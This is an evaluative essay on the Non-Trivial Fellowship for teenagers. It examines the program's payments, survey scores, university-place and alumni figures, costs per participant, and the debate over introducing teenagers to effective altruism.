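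It is unclear whether all 137 fellows still received $2,000 each in 2026. Those payments would have totaled $274,000, or $337,000 with the project grants and winners' scholarships. Leaf and Non-Trivial put the cost of running both the Fellowship and the foundations course that year at about $300,000, which presumably had to cover facilitators too. Either the $300,000 leaves out scholarships, or fellows no longer all received the payment.

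The second explanation is more likely. The two organisations listed payments to fellows as small as a $7,000 pool, so it would be strange to omit one of $274,000. The cost per place also seems to have fallen. Non-Trivial's December 2024 funding appeal implied a cost of $3,600 for each extra fellow, while the 2026 costs are about $2,200 per fellow, even including the whole foundations course. Dropping a $2,000 payment would more than account for the difference.

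Advertisements are a poor guide to the scholarships. *Online incubator with mentorship*, which an AI system wrote, mentions scholarships of up to $10,000 but no guaranteed sum. Scholarships360 still lists $2,000 for selected applicants in the 2027 round and another $10,000 for the best, but its page is partly out of date. The $2,000 is uncertain unless Non-Trivial confirms it.

The money that fellows certainly received in 2026 was unevenly distributed. The $42,000 for winners is enough for four scholarships of $10,000, the size Non-Trivial had announced, with $2,000 left over. The project grants would average about $150 if every fellow received one, so they were probably contributions to the costs of particular projects. The topic awards averaged under $900, but their winners also got mentoring from the sponsors, which may be worth more than the cash to a fellow with a technical project.

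## What is known about its effects on participants?

People who finish the Fellowship like it. Non-Trivial surveys them, and the average scores have risen each time it or Leaf has published them:

| Score out of 10 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood to recommend | 8.5 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Good use of time | 8.6 | 8.9 | 9.0 |

In 2024, fellows also rated the program 9.0 for helping them take action, 9.2 for giving them confidence that they could make a difference, and 8.2 for overall satisfaction. For 2026, Leaf and Non-Trivial added a net promoter score, which is the percentage of people answering 9 or 10 on the recommendation question minus the percentage answering 6 or below. It was +75.6, so at least 76% of respondents gave a 9 or 10, and at most 12% gave a 6 or below. The Research Foundations Program scored a little lower on likelihood to recommend, at 8.8.

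Neither organisation said how many people answered, or whether the averages included students who dropped out. Including dropouts would make little difference to the Fellowship's average, which would fall from 9.2 to 8.8 if the 12 fellows who left in 2026 had rated it 5. The foundations course's average would fall from 8.8 to 8.0 if the 115 of 532 accepted students who did not complete it had given the same rating.

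High scores are also common among programs of this kind. According to Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* (2024), fellows on its online courses gave an average score of 9.0 for likelihood to recommend, and scores were high even for an AI course whose curriculum had received far less effort than the others. That course may have been good anyway, but these scores are evidently not very sensitive to how much work goes into the teaching.

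Non-Trivial surveyed 454 former participants in 2024 to look for longer-term effects, and 164 (36%) replied. The survey went to 176 fellows from the first cohorts and 278 finalists from 2024. These finalists were probably the ones who did not go on to the Fellowship, since 420 people completed the finalist course that year and about 150 became fellows. If so, most of the people surveyed had taken only the four-week course.

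Non-Trivial published few of the results. It reported that alumni had co-authored a UN report and published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and that some promising alumni credited the program with helping them do more good. It offered to share their stories with anyone who emailed. Non-Trivial had already mentioned the UN report in its October 2023 job advertisement, ten months after applications first opened, so any teenager who co-authored it was probably doing well before the program.

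Under that advertisement, a former fellow whose team won in summer 2023 described a clearer effect. They wrote that they now planned to work on AI safety, having previously been interested in cybersecurity and finance, and credited the Fellowship with making them more confident. This is one prize-winner's plan, but it can at least be compared with their earlier interests.

### University places

Non-Trivial's most prominent outcome figure is that about 57% of fellows go to an Ivy League university or one in the top ten of the Times Higher Education ranking. The 2024 review contains the numbers behind it:

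| Group | People reporting a university place | Share at an Ivy League or top-ten university |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 fellows | 48 | 67% |
| 2024 fellows | 37 | 43% |
| 2024 finalists | 20 | 20% |

Combining the two groups of fellows gives roughly 48 people out of 85. Non-Trivial's *Support exceptional teen researchers*, a fundraising page for fellows' parents, lists the 57% under "Proven outcomes" and also mentions 450 fellows in total. A parent could easily assume the percentage covers all 450.

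The figure also doesn't show that the Fellowship helped anyone get in. Non-Trivial selects students with very high test scores, many of whom would have reached a top university anyway. The Fellowship probably came too late to help most of the 2024 fellows in the table. Their answers seem to come from the exit survey at the end of that summer's program, and anyone with a university place by then had almost certainly applied months before the program began.

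The drop from 67% to 43% may be partly chance, given the small numbers. It may also reflect who replied, since the 2023 figure comes from a follow-up survey that most recipients did not answer, and people with a place at Harvard or Oxford may have been more willing to respond. The two cohorts had almost the same average SAT score, so the later one does not look much weaker. If differences in who replied explain the gap, 43% is closer to the true rate for both cohorts.

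The difference between the 2024 fellows and the finalists is weak evidence that the program helped. Only 20% of the finalists were going to these universities, but that is four people, and Non-Trivial had picked the fellows as the stronger candidates.

### What alumni have done since

In 2026, Leaf and Non-Trivial reported on what more than 500 recent alumni had gone on to do. All of these results combine the two organisations, so it is impossible to tell how many of the people concerned were Non-Trivial fellows:

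- More than half of the alumni who reported a university were at an Ivy League or global top-ten institution.
- More than 40 had a named role as staff, an organiser or a fellow at an EA or AI safety organisation. Examples include Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity.
- Alumni had won dozens of outside grants and fellowships, including Fulbright awards, and produced dozens of publications.
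- Some had won olympiad or science fair medals, and alumni had written AI legislation that was signed into state law.

If all 40 were among the 500 alumni traced, they would be about 8% of that group. That is a lot for such small fields, but the two organisations did not explain how they chose or found the 500. Successful alumni are easier to find and more likely to send in news. Some alumni may also have won their medals before the fellowship, since Non-Trivial recruits through olympiads and science fairs.

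Non-Trivial warned in 2024 that its impact was hard to assess because people aged 14 to 20 usually need several years before they can help solve pressing problems. It looked instead at the talent of its applicants, participants' ratings, and stories from alumni who credited the program with some of their impact. Applicants' talent is not evidence of what the program does for them. Impact is still largely too early to assess, since someone who joined the first cohort at 16 would now be about 20 and probably still at university.

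### A comparison with rejected applicants

Tracking fellows for longer will not solve the selection problem. Even if many of them are running laboratories in 2040, they might have done so without the fellowship. Non-Trivial would also need to know what happened to similar students who did not take part.

In 2023 Leaf ran its own residential program, the Changemakers Fellowship. Three months later, it compared the students it had accepted with applicants it had narrowly rejected, adjusting statistically for differences between them. Students just above and just below a cut-off should be similar, so a later difference between the groups is more likely to come from the program. Leaf found some positive changes but called the results disappointing for the money spent, and stopped prioritising residential programs.

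That result cannot be applied directly to Non-Trivial, whose programs are longer, online and project-based, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on participants' impressions.

Non-Trivial could make the same comparison. If all the 2026 fellows came from that year's foundations course, about 280 other students took the course but not the Fellowship. But with only 40 students on each side of the cut-off, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points in an outcome such as choosing a career in biosecurity could easily be due to chance. Non-Trivial would have to combine data from several years and persuade rejected students to keep answering surveys.

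### Cost per participant

Leaf and Non-Trivial put the cost of both programs in 2026 at about $300,000. Divided by 542 completions (417 of the course and 125 of the Fellowship), that is about $550 per completion. But most or all fellows are counted twice, once for each program. If they all completed the course that year, the cost was about $720 per person.

The true cost is probably higher. Non-Trivial's annual budget in July 2025 was £600,000, or roughly $800,000, which would put the cost of each completion at about $1,500. Some of the difference between the $800,000 and the $300,000 may be savings from joining Leaf, but the $300,000 probably also omits shared costs such as management, outreach and curriculum development. Leaf excludes curriculum development, facilitator training, legal fees and insurance from the costs of its own cohorts. The $300,000 may also omit the $70,000 of grants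 and prizes, and it presumably excludes the value of volunteer judges' and speakers' time.

Open Philanthropy's lead grantmaker thought in 2024 that the program was worth funding. The estimates behind this judgement suggested only that Non-Trivial met the cost-effectiveness bar "for this kind of outreach work", and Non-Trivial quoted the conclusion without the estimates.

Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial — Exit Grant* (2025) lists even the final grant under building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks. A fellow who loved the program and became an excellent heart surgeon would presumably add little to that capacity.

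### Should anyone introduce teenagers to EA?

Non-Trivial has introduced some teenagers to effective altruism (EA). Harris (2023), in *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA*, collected answers from 63 British teenagers in Leaf's programs who had heard of EA. Non-Trivial, Leaf and school were among the most common places where they first or mainly heard about it.

Earlier effective altruism (EA) outreach to high school students had achieved very little. *High School EA Outreach* (Low et al., 2019) collects reports from people who had run workshops, clubs and lessons in schools. One contributor, Brenton Mayer of 80,000 Hours, estimated that more than five years of full-time work had led three students to join a university group or change career because of EA. Catherine Low, a former teacher, suggested that a longer fellowship for highly promising students might do better.

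The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris agreed in *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (2020), arguing that the failed programs had been too short and had barely selected their students. He thought a few videos would not have won over a random group of undergraduates either. He wrote that students who learn about EA's ideas earlier can use them when choosing a degree and have more free time to think, and that many of the most dedicated people he knew had heard of EA at school. He also suggested that younger people might be easier to "convert" because they have lower standards for whether someone is knowledgeable or interesting.

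That last point is an advantage for a recruiter but not obviously for the student. Several people objected to the word "convert", and Shlegeris replied that it was a standard marketing term.

He also saw drawbacks. Young people might give up interests such as doing mathematics for fun, feel alienated from ordinary life, or become disoriented by thinking about AI risk. They also take longer to become useful. If work loses 10% of its value with each year of delay, recruiting someone four years younger is worth 0.9⁴, or about 66%, as much. He thought lower recruitment costs could make up for this.

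In reply, Peter Hurford pointed out that school students could lose interest during four years of university, before they start a career. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed, and added that ordinary advice to school students, such as studying quantitative subjects to keep their options open, is already fairly good. He thought EA had more to add later, when people choose a cause.

Commenters in the thread discussed data from the 2019 EA Survey, in which people who got involved at 17 were about as engaged as those who started at 22 or 23. But the survey mostly reaches people who are still interested, so it cannot show how many teenagers lost interest.

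Hurford also suggested that "good students" try hard to please authority figures and may enthusiastically endorse EA views they do not hold very strongly. This matters for Non-Trivial's surveys because fellows who say that it gave them confidence are answering the organisation that mentored them and awards the prizes, so politeness may account for some of the 9.2.

Another commenter found outreach to school students more ethically questionable than outreach to undergraduates, because younger people are more impressionable. This person had attended ESPR, a residential summer program for mathematically talented teenagers, at 17 and found it very positive, but knew others who had not. When someone objected that teenagers will absorb values from somewhere anyway, the reply was that most of those influences are weaker and less deliberate, and that EA's values are unusually all-embracing. Another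 reader objected that parents have views too, and that a parent might reasonably be angry if a child changed career plans or gave away money because of a program. I found no reply to that objection.

Another commenter said that ESPR had failed to protect students from someone later credibly accused of serious abuse, and thought this a strong reason not to expand such work without evidence that the lessons had been learned. Non-Trivial is online, which removes the particular dangers of a residential program, but it still needs safeguards because it puts people aged 14 to 20 in touch with one another and with older mentors. In 2024 it updated its risk assessments and had lawyers review them.

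In 2026, someone who had discovered EA near the end of school worried that Leaf and Non-Trivial could take over a student's worldview, even without anyone intending it, and that young people would defer to the movement's celebrities. The writer had been unsure what to do with their life, and joining a community of people doing good had seemed too obvious a choice to question. EA soon became part of their identity, and they feared the programs could affect teenagers in the same way. They acknowledged that the courses were not explicitly about EA, that Non-Trivial explained its relationship to the movement well, and that their own evidence was anecdotal. They did not describe taking part in either program.

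### Non-Trivial's response

Non-Trivial had reviewed this risk two years earlier, in 2024. It uses the term "intellectual autonomy" for participants forming their own views of the ideas they encounter, particularly those associated with EA. After the review, it rewrote its worksheets and curriculum, included more criticism of EA, and held events and online discussions about it. It also changed the prize rubric so that judges would not favour any cause.

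These changes are sensible and address the worry more directly than a general promise of open-mindedness would. But Non-Trivial reviewed itself, and it did not publish the problems it found or whether the changes worked. The 2026 report also does not include a score for Non-Trivial's 2025 goal that participants feel empowered to choose their own problem.

That report describes an "excellent safety record" for the foundations course, with no reports of harm from content, ideology or relationships through either the feedback form or an anonymous one. It has no equivalent statement about the Fellowship. The absence of complaints is evidence against bullying or distress, which students would probably recognise as harm. It is much weaker evidence against undue influence, because a student who has adopted a worldview too quickly will usually think it is correct.

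Non-Trivial's public statements are consistent with a gradual move away from promoting particular causes. McIntyre's *Announcing Non-Trivial, an EA learning platform for teenagers* (2022) gave the organization's goal as increasing the number of people working on the world's most important problems. One student praised the lessons for "subtly teaching EA principles", which is close to what critics fear. The mission statement still singled out existential risks in May 2024, but the version in a July 2025 advertisement for a chief executive did not. The advertisement asked for someone who enjoyed teaching people to use methods such as rough numerical estimation.

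The incentives have changed less. Every sponsor Non-Trivial announced for its 2026 topic awards worked on AI, biosecurity, animal welfare or EA-style career advice. These awards made up only a seventh of the prize money, but a fellow choosing between AI policy and, say, housing could see that only AI policy had its own award.

Leaf and Non-Trivial also count alumni joining EA or AI safety organisations, or starting university groups, as successes. They reported that a question on their application forms had produced more than 15,000 newsletter subscriptions for six organisations, including 80,000 Hours. This is more than one subscription for every application they reported in 2026, and they rejected most applicants. Signing up for a newsletter is a small step, and joining an AI safety group may be a well-considered choice. But an organisation that reports these numbers to supporters has a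 reason to prefer that participants reach some conclusions over others, whatever its worksheets encourage.

Among students on Leaf's winter 2026 courses, 82.5% said their views on the most pressing global problems had shifted. Good arguments, pressure to agree, or both could produce that result. To tell these apart, it would help to know which problems students favoured before and after, how many became more sceptical of EA, and whether they still held their new views a few years later.
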